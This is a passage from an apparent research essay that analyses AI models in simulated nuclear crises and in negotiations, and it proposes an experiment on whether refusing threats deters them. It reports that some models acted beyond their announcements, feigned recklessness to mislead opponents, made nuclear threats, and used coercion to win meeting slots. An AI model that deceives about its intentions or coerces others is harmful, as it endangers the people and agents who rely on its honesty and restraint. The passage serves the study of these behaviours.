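The models also misread records they could see. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but its mid-level actions exceeded them 70% of the time and its high-level actions 60% of the time. Its opponents had this pattern in memory but did not adapt to it. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to poor self-control and did not consider that it might be deliberate. Accidents made records harder to read, since only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Some models tried to exploit this by letting an opponent believe they were reckless.

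No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing, yet both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of games. This is weak evidence that refusing to concede fails to deter threats, because a player could gain territory by force and so didn't need a concession to profit. GPT-5.2's record also reflected how likely it was to retaliate, which affects how risky it is to threaten the model.

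Making threats did not work especially well either. The opponent stepped down after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that had reached tactical use. The successes came from models that had already shown they would follow through.

Payne also concludes that high credibility on both sides sped up conflict, but the evidence is thin. Both sides were highly credible when Claude played itself and when GPT-5.2 played itself, yet the first game ended in seven turns and the second lasted 40. The comparison between games with and without deadlines is also weak, because the scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in other ways too. GPT-5.2 developed its reputation for restraint during play, rather than having it assigned by Payne, so its opponents may have been responding partly to its weak position. Newer models may behave differently.

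Negotiations with lower stakes can also break down under pressure. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate meeting times as equals. Coercion often won an agent the slot it wanted, but failed negotiations largely cancelled out the gain.

An agent that refuses threats also has to tell them apart from offers. Smith and colleagues list a study of this by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, as forthcoming.

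### An experiment that would test deterrence

None of these experiments varied a target's known policy and measured how often other models then threatened it. Researchers could run such an experiment with the three-move game from the first section. One model would play a supplier's agent that can trade at the usual price, walk away or make a threat. A simple program would play the target and concede with a fixed probability, chosen at random from 0, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100%.

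In some games the supplier's agent would know nothing about the target's policy. In others it would see a written statement of the policy, the target's instructions, or a list of the target's past responses. With the payoffs used so far, an agent that maximised its own profit would threaten a target known to concede 30% of the time, but not one known to concede 20% of the time. If the demand rose to 1,000, it would also threaten a target known to concede 10% of the time.

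Many models may rarely make threats because their developers trained them not to. Such a model would not threaten a target known to refuse, but that would not show that the target's refusal had deterred it. The researchers would first have to measure how often the model threatens a target that always gives in. If it threatened that target in 40% of games and the known refuser in only 20%, they would need about 80 games with each target to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

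Other versions could test the conditions for deterrence separately. If looking up the target's policy used up a turn, researchers could see whether the agent still checked it. They could make the agent commit itself before it sees the policy in some games and afterwards in others. In a series of games, some targets could announce that they will refuse and then concede, and the researchers could record how soon the agent stopped acting on such announcements.

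They should also add up the target's losses instead of only counting threats. In the running example, a target that refuses a committed threatener loses five times as much as one that pays. If a known policy of refusal cut the rate of threats from 40% to 20%, the refuser would still lose two and a half times as much as the payer overall. The policy would leave the refuser better off only if it brought the rate below 8%.
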